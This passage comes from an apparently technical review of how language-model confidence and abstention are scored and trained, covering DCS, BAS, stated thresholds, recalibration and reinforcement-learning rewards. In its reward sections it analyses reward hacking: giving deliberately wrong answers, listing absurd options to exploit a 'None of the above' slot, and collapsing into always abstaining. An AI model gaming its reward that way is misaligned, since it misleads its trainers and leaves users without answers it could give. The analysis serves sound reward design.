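The last common method has two steps. The model first answers the question, then receives its own answer and judges whether it is true. The probability it gives to the token "True" is its confidence, which researchers call P(True). For a closed model, they can ask the model to give a number in the second step instead.

The result of the second step depends on how the researcher phrases the question, and a model that tends to agree with whatever it reads will approve its own errors. The method also gives a confidence for only one answer at a time. If the researcher applies it to several rival answers, the confidences may not add up to 1, so the researcher would need a rule for rescaling them before using a score such as DCS.

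### The DCS experiment

Burns used likelihoods, normalised for length. He tested six models, each small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, on 12 existing benchmarks. He added an abstention option to every question and worded it to resemble the other answers in length and format. The prompts warned that mistakes might lose points and that abstaining would score 0.

On half the benchmarks, all six models had a negative average DCS. The highest average on any benchmark was 0.19, for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. Its accuracy there was 0.678. Burns concludes that many models are systematically overconfident, and in the abstract calls the negative scores a sign of "significant tendencies towards hallucination".

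The gap between 0.19 and 0.678 is less bad than it looks, because the two numbers are on different scales. A model that is right 67.8% of the time and always fully certain would have a DCS of 0.356, since each error subtracts a point. That subtraction accounts for about two thirds of the gap, and the rest comes from how the model spread its probability (own calculation).

### Whether a negative score means hallucination

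A negative average doesn't show that the model favoured any particular wrong answer. An even spread over more than two answers already scores below zero, and this remains true if "I don't know" gets an equal share. With k answers, the score of this uniform report is

(1/(k + 1))² − ((k − 1)/(k + 1))² = −k(k − 2)/(k + 1)²

This is 0 for two options, −0.32 for four and −0.66 for ten. The next table compares these baselines with the published averages. It leaves out TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, because the number of options varies between its questions.

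| Benchmark | Options | DCS of a uniform report | Lowest and highest model average | Models above the uniform report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 2 | 0 | 0.006 to 0.102 | 6 of 6 |
| PIQA | 2 | 0 | 0.002 to 0.033 | 6 of 6 |
| Winogender | 2 | 0 | 0.001 to 0.185 | 6 of 6 |
| Winogrande | 2 | 0 | −0.001 to 0.014 | 5 of 6 |
| ARC | 4 | −0.32 | −0.245 to −0.106 | 6 of 6 |
| OpenBookQA | 4 | −0.32 | −0.213 to −0.115 | 6 of 6 |
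| SciQ | 4 | −0.32 | −0.210 to 0.090 | 6 of 6 |
| MMLU | 4 | −0.32 | −0.338 to 0.190 | 5 of 6 |
| HellaSwag | 4 | −0.32 | −0.372 to −0.190 | 4 of 6 |
| GPQA | 4 | −0.32 | −0.447 to −0.216 | 1 of 6 |
| MMLU Pro | 10 | −0.66 | −0.615 to −0.346 | 6 of 6 |

(Baselines and last column: own calculation.)

The number of options largely predicts whether the average scores are positive or negative. All four benchmarks with two options have averages near or above zero, and every benchmark on which all the models scored below zero has more than two options. On the five such benchmarks in the table, 23 of the 30 averages are still better than the uniform report's.

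The sign of the DCS can be misleading, as it is on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short text. Llama 3.1 8B ranked the right continuation first 69% of the time, but its DCS was −0.278, not far from that of a report with no preferences. When it ranked the right answer first, it gave that answer an average probability of only 26%, while an even split over the five responses would give 20%. On MMLU the average was 78% (own calculations from the confidence-weighted accuracy that Burns also publishes).

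So on HellaSwag the model usually chose the right answer, but it gave the options almost equal probabilities. Its negative score is not evidence that it was confident in wrong answers. Length normalisation would even out the probabilities in this way, because HellaSwag's options are whole phrases while MMLU's are single letters, but the paper doesn't test this explanation.

Results on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, better support Burns's interpretation. Five of the six models scored below −0.32. They were right only 29% to 37% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, and almost never ranked the abstention option first.

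### What the abstention option measured

The published accuracy and ternary scores also show how often each model ranked abstention first. The ternary score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so accuracy minus the ternary score is the share of wrong answers. The remaining responses are abstentions. The table shows the results for the five larger models (own calculation). It omits the sixth, DialoGPT, an old chat model that Burns included to demonstrate negative scores.

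| Benchmark | Wording of the abstention option | Questions on which it ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | (?) | Under 1% |
| MMLU | ? | Under 1% |
| MMLU Pro | ? | Under 1% |
| SciQ | don't know | 8% to 31% |
| OpenBookQA | I do not know | 42% to 95% |
| PIQA | I do not know | 51% to 100% |
| ARC | I don't know. | 65% to 96% |

Models chose the abstention option more often on ARC than on GPQA, even though ARC's school science questions are far easier. Difficulty can't explain this, since models would abstain more on GPQA if the option measured ignorance. The likely cause is the format. On ARC, the option was "I don't know", a common phrase that the prompt had just quoted, and it competed with right answers that may be unusual sentences. On GPQA, the option was a question mark, which competed with single letters. Other differences between the benchmarks may also have contributed.

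This also explains why Llama 3.1 8B had an accuracy of exactly 0% on COPA, PIQA and Winogender, even though each offers only two answers. Two other models had 0% on COPA, and DialoGPT had 0% on PIQA. In all six cases the ternary score was also exactly 0, so the models gave no wrong answers either. They ranked "I don't know" first on every question. Burns suggests that these models failed to understand the instructions, but the prompt allowed that answer.

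Their DCS was slightly positive in these cases, at most 0.034. Burns takes this as evidence that DCS can recover knowledge that accuracy misses. It is some evidence, but weak, because the right answer tended to get only a little more probability than the wrong one and much less than "I don't know".

DCS also ranks models differently from accuracy. The small DeepSeek model had the highest accuracy averaged over the 12 benchmarks, 44%, but came fifth in DCS. On GPQA, DialoGPT had the best DCS with an accuracy of under 5%, because it ranked the abstention option first on 81% of the questions. Abstaining is the right policy for a model that can't answer graduate-level science questions, but DialoGPT probably arrived at it by accident, since it also ranked abstention first on 79% of ARC questions.

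### The BAS benchmark

Wu and colleagues used stated confidence, so they avoided the problem of wording an abstention option. In a benchmark published in April 2026, they asked 12 models to answer each question and give the probability that the answer was right. The questions came from SimpleQA, MedQA (four-choice questions in the style of a medical licensing exam) and AIME (an American mathematics competition).

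The results depended heavily on the task. On MedQA, every model had a positive BAS, from 0.39 for Phi-4 to 0.76 for DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3.2. On SimpleQA, every score was negative, and DeepSeek-R1 had the best at −0.48. Scores varied most on AIME, from 0.57 for GPT-oss-120B to −6.52 for Phi-4.

A good score on MedQA partly reflects accuracy. A model that gave its own accuracy, a, as its confidence on every question would have an average BAS of a + (1 − a) ln(1 − a). For DeepSeek-R1, which was right 92.1% of the time, this baseline is 0.72, and its actual score was only 0.04 higher. Six of the 12 models beat their baselines by about 0.04 or more, five roughly matched theirs, and Phi-4 fell 0.10 short (own calculation).

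The extreme scores on AIME depend partly on the cutoff of 0.9999. Phi-4 solved 15% of the problems, so it would have scored −6.83 if it had claimed full confidence in every answer. With a cutoff of 0.99, it would have scored −2.92 (own calculation). Phi-4 was badly overconfident with either cutoff. The AIME results are also imprecise because they cover only two years of the competition.

One comparison on SimpleQA shows what BAS can detect that other measures miss:

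| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AURC | BAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.4% | 0.681 | 0.75 | −2.97 |
| Mistral Medium | 20.2% | 0.688 | 0.74 | −1.26 |

The models are almost identical on the first three measures. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference in BAS to Llama giving more wrong answers with confidence close to 100%. Raising the confidence in a wrong answer from 95% to 99.99% widens its gap in ECE by only five percentage points, but lowers its BAS from −2.05 to −8.21 (own calculation). Someone who relies only on answers with confidence close to 100% would be much worse off with Llama, but the difference would matter far less to someone who accepts anything above 80%.

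### Changing the question and recalibrating

Wu and colleagues tried other ways of asking five of the models for their confidence on SimpleQA. In one, the model judged its own answer in a separate step. In another, it listed three candidate answers with probabilities adding up to 1, and the top candidate counted as its answer.

They also tried *recalibration*, which corrects the model's stated confidences without changing the model. They used 1,000 questions with known answers to fit a rule that converts each stated confidence into the share of answers that were right at that level. The rule, called isotonic regression, never gives a lower result for a higher stated confidence. They then applied it to 1,000 other questions.

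The last column shows what each model would earn by stating its overall accuracy on every question (own calculation):

| Model | One stated confidence | Separate judgement | Three candidates | Recalibrated | Constant report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −3.86 | −0.94 | −0.42 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| GPT-oss-120B | −0.66 | −0.61 | −0.22 | 0.000 | 0.008 |
| Grok-3 Mini | −0.86 | −0.92 | −0.50 | 0.026 | 0.021 |
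| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.97 | −2.05 | −0.25 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Phi-4 | −3.63 | −3.60 | −0.61 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

Listing three candidates helped every model and hardly changed accuracy. It also needs only one response, compared with two for a separate judgement. Combining the methods was worse than listing candidates alone. Despite the improvement from listing candidates, every score in the first three columns is negative.

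Recalibration removed almost all the harm and reduced expected calibration error (ECE), which had ranged from 0.61 to 0.89, to 0.06 or less. But the recalibrated scores are very close to what each model would have got by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question. Llama answered 19.4% of the questions correctly, so reporting 19.4% every time would have scored 0.020. Its recalibrated score was 0.024, and the difference is smaller than the published margin of error of 0.007. If its confidence had perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones, it would have scored 0.194.

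The gain therefore came from lowering the numbers to a realistic level, and there is little sign that the lowered numbers helped users tell which answers to trust. Consistent with this, the paper also reports that 50 questions with known answers were about as good as 1,000 for learning the rule for GPT-oss-120B, as one would expect if learning it mostly meant estimating a single number, the model's accuracy. A rule learned on one set of questions may also fail on an easier or harder set, where the model's accuracy would be different.

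Recalibration is still useful because a user who sees "19%" knows to check the answer. But a BAS close to zero shouldn't count as evidence of self-knowledge until the researcher has compared it with the constant report's score.

### Newer models

Both experiments used old models and none of the frontier models released in 2026, so their scores don't describe what current systems can do. Burns's six models include DialoGPT, from 2019, and the newest is a small DeepSeek model from May 2025. Wu and colleagues' set includes GPT-4o, from May 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2, from late 2025.

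*ConfidenceBench*, published in July 2026, covers some newer models, although it reports squared error and ECE instead of BAS. The constant report is a useful comparison here too, and its average squared error is a(1 − a) (own calculation):

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Squared error | Squared error of a constant report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
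| GPT-5 | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The top three models clearly beat the constant report, so their confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones. Flash-Lite did much worse than the constant report despite being a 2026 model. The GPT-5 figures cover 577 answers and the figures for the two leading models cover 600, so the questions may not be exactly the same.

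Some frontier models are still overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (September 2026) tested models that search for evidence before they answer. GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence of at least 90%. In the easier version of the test, these answers had an average confidence of 98.5%, and 83% of them were right. A model with 83% accuracy would have a BAS of 0.27 if it always gave a confidence of 98.5%, and 0.53 if it always gave 83% (own calculation). Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the same version and mildly overconfident when the evidence was harder to find.

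BAS has started to appear in tests of *agents*, systems that carry out a task in many steps. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (October 2026) reports large negative scores for both stated confidence and repeated sampling, because both gave almost full confidence to failed attempts. Repeated sampling relies on agreement between samples, so it can't detect a mistake that the agent makes every time.

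## Whether models respond when the score is stated or trained on

A scoring rule changes what a model does only if the model is given the rule and follows it, or if training rewards the model for scoring well. Researchers have written thresholds into prompts to test whether models abstain more when errors are penalized more, and they have used proper scores and threshold scores as training rewards.

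### Frontier models told the threshold

The open-rubric experiment by Kalai and colleagues, described earlier, also tests whether models follow a stated threshold. The same four frontier models answered the SimpleQA questions without the safeguard against false answers, both with an instruction never to abstain and at stated thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. In all cases but one, they abstained more as the threshold rose.

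The models still answered too often. The table below gives their scores on the scale where an abstention is worth 0, using the results Moon quotes for the two stricter thresholds. It also shows what the model would have scored in each case by answering every question, at the accuracy it had when told never to abstain (own calculation).

| Model | 0.5: actual | 0.5: answering everything | 0.75: actual | 0.75: answering everything | 0.9: actual | 0.9: answering everything |
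|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.46 | 0.42 | −0.05 | −0.16 | −1.50 | −1.90 |
| GPT-5 | 0.18 | 0.00 | −0.31 | −1.00 | −1.34 | −4.00 |
| Grok 4 | 0.22 | −0.02 | −0.17 | −1.04 | −1.19 | −4.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | −0.08 | −0.20 | −1.16 | −1.01 | −4.40 |

Abstaining helped every model at every threshold, and at 0.9 it raised the scores of GPT-5, Grok 4 and Opus 4.5 by about three points per question. But at 0.75 and 0.9, all four models would have scored higher by declining every question. Gemini's score of −1.50 at 0.9 means that at most 75% of its answers were right, when the rule required more than 90%. For the other three models, the limit is between 77% and 80% (own calculation).

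These scores don't show what went wrong. A model could apply the threshold perfectly but overestimate its chance of being right, or it could estimate that chance well but largely ignore the threshold. Better calibration would help only in the first case.

A smaller test shows that a model can respond strongly to a simpler instruction. With no rule in the prompt, GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of the questions and got 16.0% right. When Kalai and colleagues told it never to abstain, it declined only 1.5% and got 21.8% right. Only about 9% of the additional answers were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave without a rule (own calculation), so its refusals had mostly been sensible. Following a threshold is harder, because the model has to compare the threshold in the prompt with its own confidence, which the prompt doesn't give.

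### What following a threshold requires

Moon looked for the cause of such failures in small open models. To follow a stated threshold and gain from it, a model has to meet three requirements:

- Abstention must be a reply that the model can give.
- The model must apply the threshold to a probability of being right.
- It must have a usable estimate of that probability, and use it.

A high abstention rate is evidence only that the model meets the first requirement.

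Moon tested 12 checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training) from four model families with 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. The main test had 1,000 trivia questions and used Kalai and colleagues' wording of the rule. At a threshold of 0.75, every checkpoint scored below zero, from −0.23 to −1.08.

On half of the questions, Moon also tried adding one line to the prompt: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows how often the models abstained.

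| Models | Prompt | No rule | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the 12 checkpoints | Without the line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| | With the line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | Without the line | 7% | 19% | 17% | 19% |
| | With the line | 42% | 63% | 66% | 66% |
| Phi-4 | Without the line | 6% | 17% | 16% | 14% |
| | With the line | 18% | 38% | 40% | 41% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the extra line raised the checkpoints' average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the same increase lowered it by 5.5 points, although under the rule abstention should rise with the threshold.

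A model that already abstains on 93% of questions has little room to abstain more, but Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, two larger models that Moon also tested, had plenty of room and moved by only about three points. Other wording changes had far larger effects. At the same threshold of 0.75, the 12 checkpoints abstained on 24% of questions when the prompt described the rule as point penalties, and on 35% and 10% with two paraphrases of it. They abstained on 55% when the prompt simply permitted "I don't know" and gave no threshold.

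A model that declines a question at a threshold of 0.5 should also decline it at 0.9, unless its belief has changed. Moon checked this at five thresholds without the extra line. Depending on the checkpoint, between 1.4% and 40.1% of the questions got decisions that no fixed belief could explain. Moon doesn't count all of these as failures, because the stated threshold might itself have changed what a model believed.

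With the extra line, decisions were almost consistent, but this is weak evidence of compliance. The final OLMo 3 model declined 97% of the questions at a threshold of 0.5, which would follow the rule if it assigned nearly all its answers a less than even chance of being right. When Moon made it answer everything, it got 32% of the declined questions right, so some of the refusals were probably mistakes.

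### Supplying the probability

To test the second requirement separately, Moon gave the models the probability that their answer was right. Each prompt contained a question, the model's own answer, the probability (70%, for example) and the rule, then asked whether to give the answer or abstain. At 70%, a model should give the answer if the threshold is 0.5 and abstain if it is 0.9.

Moon scored the responses with a measure that is 1 for a model that follows the rule exactly and 0 for one that ignores the threshold. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 gave their own assessment of the answer about as much weight as the stated probability, which may partly explain the low average. OLMo 3 relied mainly on the stated probability, so its failure is better evidence that a model doesn't apply the threshold.

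The average rose to 0.182 when the prompt described the choice without a real question, and the three Tulu 3 checkpoints reached 0.30 to 0.51. Qwen3-14B reached 0.46 even with real questions. But when it had to estimate the probability itself, the threshold hardly affected how often it declined, as the table shows. Being able to compare two numbers in a prompt is therefore not enough to make a model respond to the threshold when it has to estimate the probability.

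Moon's results also depend on what counts as abstaining. Of the replies without the extra line, 12.7% declared an abstention in the first sentence, and the grading model counted another 7.7% as abstentions based on their content. For three of the four families, nearly all the abstentions were undeclared, and a search for phrases like "I don't know" would have found almost none of them.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

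If a model doesn't apply the threshold reliably, a program can do it instead. Moon had each model answer every question, recalibrated its P(True) for each answer with isotonic regression, and released an answer only if the recalibrated probability exceeded the threshold. Raising the threshold can then never increase the number of answers released.

The next table compares this with the models' own decisions when the prompt included the "I abstain" line. Scores are averages over the 12 checkpoints, rescaled so that an abstention is worth 0 (own calculation).

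| Threshold | Answered: model decides | Answered: program decides | Accuracy: model decides | Accuracy: program decides | Score: model decides | Score: program decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | 82% | 71% | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | 84% | 82% | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | 81% | 89% | −0.05 | 0.01 |

The program did much better at 0.5 because it released far more answers, including many less certain ones that were still worth giving. At 0.75 the difference was too small to be clear. At 0.9, changing the grades of about three replies per checkpoint would have removed the difference.

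The comparison favours the program in one respect, because Moon recalibrated P(True) using known answers from the same set of questions. The program applies the threshold to the probability it is given and can't correct one that is wrong for the questions being asked. When the known answers came from TriviaQA and the test questions from PopQA, which has many obscure facts, the program released too many answers, and at a threshold of 0.75 it scored worse than declining everything. With the two sets swapped, it leaned towards declining but still clearly beat the models' own decisions at a threshold of 0.5. Without recalibration, the score at 0.75 was −0.40 (own rescaling).

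### Whether confidence drives abstention

Moon's models might fail to follow thresholds because their decisions to abstain have little to do with confidence. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested the link between confidence and abstention in larger models. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into four-option questions with no option to abstain, and recorded each model's answers and token probabilities. They calibrated these probabilities on other questions. Then they asked the 1,000 questions again with a fifth option for abstaining.

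GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its earlier confidence predicted these abstentions far better than the question's difficulty or topic did. An increase of ten percentage points in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%, though nobody had given it a threshold. The other three models, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B, showed a similar pattern.

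A correlation like this could arise if something else affected both confidence and abstention. Kumaran and colleagues therefore intervened on Gemma, whose internal activations are accessible. They took 25 questions on which Gemma strongly favored its answer over abstaining and 25 on which it favored it only weakly, and calculated the average difference in activations between the two groups. They then added or subtracted this difference while Gemma processed new questions, a technique called *activation steering*. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% when they subtracted the difference at the greatest strength, and 7.0% when they added it.

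This is strong evidence that the intervention controls abstention, but weaker evidence that it works by changing the model's estimate of whether it is right. Kumaran and colleagues selected the two groups by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of the abstention option. Gemma chooses whichever option has the highest probability, so changing that gap could change its choice directly. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence, but their measure of the shift includes the probability of the abstention option, which nearly determines the choice. The argument that the quantity is confidence therefore depends partly on the earlier finding, for which they measured probabilities before the model could abstain.

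The steering result also shows that abstention can follow confidence without being very useful. When steering reduced the share of questions Gemma answered from 93% to 33.5%, accuracy on the answered questions rose only from 53.7% to 59.2%, because Gemma's confidence contained too little information to pick out the questions it would answer correctly.

In a final test, Kumaran and colleagues prompted the models to abstain when their confidence was below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it was far too cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%. Moon notes that it abstained on 47% of the questions when the threshold was 10%. The same prompt had almost no effect on Gemma, so the team tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold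 of 100%.

These experiments suggest that confidence influences whether a model abstains, and that larger models adjust somewhat to a stated threshold. Abstention also depends on the model's own caution and the prompt's wording, so stating a score in the prompt influences a model's answers but does not reliably lead it to maximize that score.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning can use the score as the reward. The model produces many responses, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Habits that raise the score therefore become more common, even if the model doesn't understand the scoring rule.

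Damani and colleagues proposed the best-known reward of this kind, which is correctness minus the squared error of the stated confidence. Squared error alone would be a bad reward, because a model could get a perfect score by giving a nonsense answer with 0% confidence. Adding a point for correctness makes an honest attempt earn more on average than the nonsense answer.

The relative weight of the two parts matters. If squared error counts λ times as much as correctness, an honest attempt with probability p of being right has an expected reward of

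p − λp(1 − p)

When λ is larger than 1, this is negative for every p below 1 − 1/λ. With λ = 2, the model would score higher by giving a deliberately wrong answer whenever its best answer had less than a 50% chance of being correct (own derivation). Equal weights are the strictest setting that avoids this problem.

Damani and colleagues compared a model trained this way with one trained on correctness alone. Accuracy was about the same, but ECE was 0.03 instead of 0.37 on HotpotQA, where each question requires combining several facts, and 0.10 instead of 0.26 on mathematics. This effect is much larger than any effect of a stated threshold in the prompting experiments, but it concerns a different behaviour. The model learned to attach a realistic confidence level to every answer, and the reader still has to decide which answers to use.

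This reward also avoids pushing a weak model to abstain. An attempt with a 30% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.09. Under a threshold score with t = 0.75, the same attempt would have an expected score of −1.8 (own calculation).

### Rewarding several answers

The same idea extends to a model that lists several answers with a probability for each. Suppose the reward gives one point if the right answer is on the list and subtracts the squared error of every listed probability. An answer with probability qᵢ of being right adds qᵢ to the expected first part. If the model reports that probability honestly, the answer also costs qᵢ(1 − qᵢ) in expected squared error. The expected reward for the whole list is therefore

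Σᵢ qᵢ²

where the sum covers the listed answers (own derivation). Each plausible answer adds something, so a model that may list three should list its three likeliest. For the belief 40/31/27/2, listing only the first answer earns 0.16 on average, and listing the first two earns 0.26.

Scoring a complete distribution is harder when the model writes its own options. On a multiple-choice test, the options are fixed, and a model gets its best expected Brier score by reporting its true beliefs. On open-ended questions, a model trained only on the Brier score could exploit the "None of the above" option in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* by listing only absurd answers and putting 100% on that option. It would get a perfect score of 0, while a model that listed plausible answers and honestly reported probabilities of 40%, 31%, 27% and 2% would average −0.67.

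As with a single answer, the solution is to reward correctness as well. If the reward gives one point when the right answer is on the list and adds half the Brier score, its expected value for an honest report is

½(Σᵢ qᵢ² + Q²)

where Q is the total probability of the listed answers. The honest list now earns 0.66 and the absurd list 0, and adding a plausible answer always raises the expected reward (own derivation).

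*Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* found that after reinforcement learning, asking for a distribution still worked better than asking for a single confidence. The advantage seen with prompting therefore did not come only from compensating for a lack of training.

### Training with threshold scores

Rewarding the choice between answering and abstaining is more direct, but the simplest way for a model to improve its reward may be to stop answering. Suppose it is right 40% of the time and the threshold is 0.75. Its answers then average −1.4 points (own calculation), while an abstention scores 0. Abstaining on everything immediately improves the score and doesn't require the model to know which 40% of its answers are right, which takes longer to learn.

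Once a model almost always abstains, some training methods can no longer correct it. These methods sample several responses to each question and compare each reward with the average of the others. If every response is an abstention, every reward is 0 and the model learns nothing from that question. With groups of eight responses, this happens on 43% of questions when the model abstains 90% of the time, and on 92% when it abstains 99% of the time (own calculation). Moon, Che, Yuan and colleagues showed in 2026 that reinforcement learning with an abstention option can collapse to always abstaining.

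Training a model for one fixed threshold seems to work better than training it to follow whatever threshold the prompt states. Moon cites a 2025 paper by Mohamadi, Wang and Li in which a single model responded only weakly to the penalty it was given. Separate models, each trained for one penalty, did better than a threshold applied outside the model when penalties were high. Jiayun Wu and colleagues, also in 2025, found that a model's decisions were still insensitive to the threshold after reinforcement learning with the threshold in the prompt.

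Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on examples of correct decisions rather than with rewards. For each of about 2,300 questions, the recalibrated P(True) determined whether the model should answer or say "I don't know" at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The trained model answered 31% of test questions at 0.5 and none at 0.9. At 0.3, which it hadn't seen in training, it answered only 17%, although a lower threshold should lead to more answers. At 0.75 it answered 1% and scored about the same as a model that always abstains.

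Training on four thresholds instead of two removed most of the inconsistency. This version answered 64% of questions at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. It had positive scores at the unseen thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6, but still gained nothing at 0.75. Both versions had learned to abstain in response to a particular prompt, so they were easy to disrupt. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words." before the question, the share of questions they answered at 0.75 rose to about 93%.

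The outcome also depends on the model. On Qwen2.5-7B, the two-threshold training raised the score at 0.75 from −0.05 to 0.09, although Moon ran this test only once, on 500 questions.

### Learning to abstain or learning to select

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza et al., 2026) compared training the answering model with training a separate component to check its answers. Both approaches started from Qwen3-14B. The reward was the threshold score multiplied by 1 − t.

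For the first approach, they trained the model by reinforcement learning at thresholds of 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9 and tested it at 0.65 and 0.85. They varied the number of responses compared at a time and whether each question appeared with one threshold or all three. In one version, they stated different thresholds in the prompt but always used 0.75 in the reward, to test whether matching the reward to the prompt matters. None of these changes produced consistent gains across three training runs each.

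In the second approach, the original model answered every question and a *selector* determined which answers to release. The selector was a copy of the model with a small set of additional trained parameters. Terven and colleagues trained it on 8,000 graded answers to predict whether an answer was right, then calibrated its predictions on 500 other questions. They compared it with the original model's P(True), calibrated on the same 500 questions.

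On TriviaQA, the selector released answers to 30.9% of the questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. Calibrated P(True) released answers to 20.2%, of which 23.0% were wrong. Per 100 questions, the selector gave about 26 right answers instead of 16, with between four and five wrong answers in both cases (own calculation). It did this by learning to rank answers better, which recalibration can't do because it changes the probabilities without changing which answers rank highest.

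The comparison doesn't prove that selection is better than reinforcement learning in general, because the reinforcement learning runs used only 504 questions, while the selector was trained on answers to 2,000. The automatic grader also required an exact match with a listed answer, so it could mark a valid answer wrong, although the TriviaQA result held when people reviewed some of the grades.

The selector, which was trained and calibrated only on TriviaQA, had the same weakness as Moon's external threshold. On NQ-Open, a different set of questions, it did better than calibrated P(True) but worse than always abstaining.

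### Training on the Distributional Correctness Score

No published study appears to train a model on DCS. Its formula suggests that such training would share the problems of a threshold score and might worsen the collapse into abstention. Let v be the expected score of a point mass on the likeliest answer. A model that puts probability m on that answer and the rest on "I don't know" has an expected score of m²v, or mv without the damping factor. The slopes with respect to m are 2mv with the damping factor and v without it.

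A model that starts out answering everything has m close to 1. If its answers lose points on average, DCS pushes it towards abstention about twice as strongly as the undamped score would. Once m has fallen to 0.05, DCS pushes it back towards answering questions it knows only a tenth as strongly as the undamped score would (own derivation). Training on DCS would therefore make it easy for a model to stop answering and hard for it to start again.
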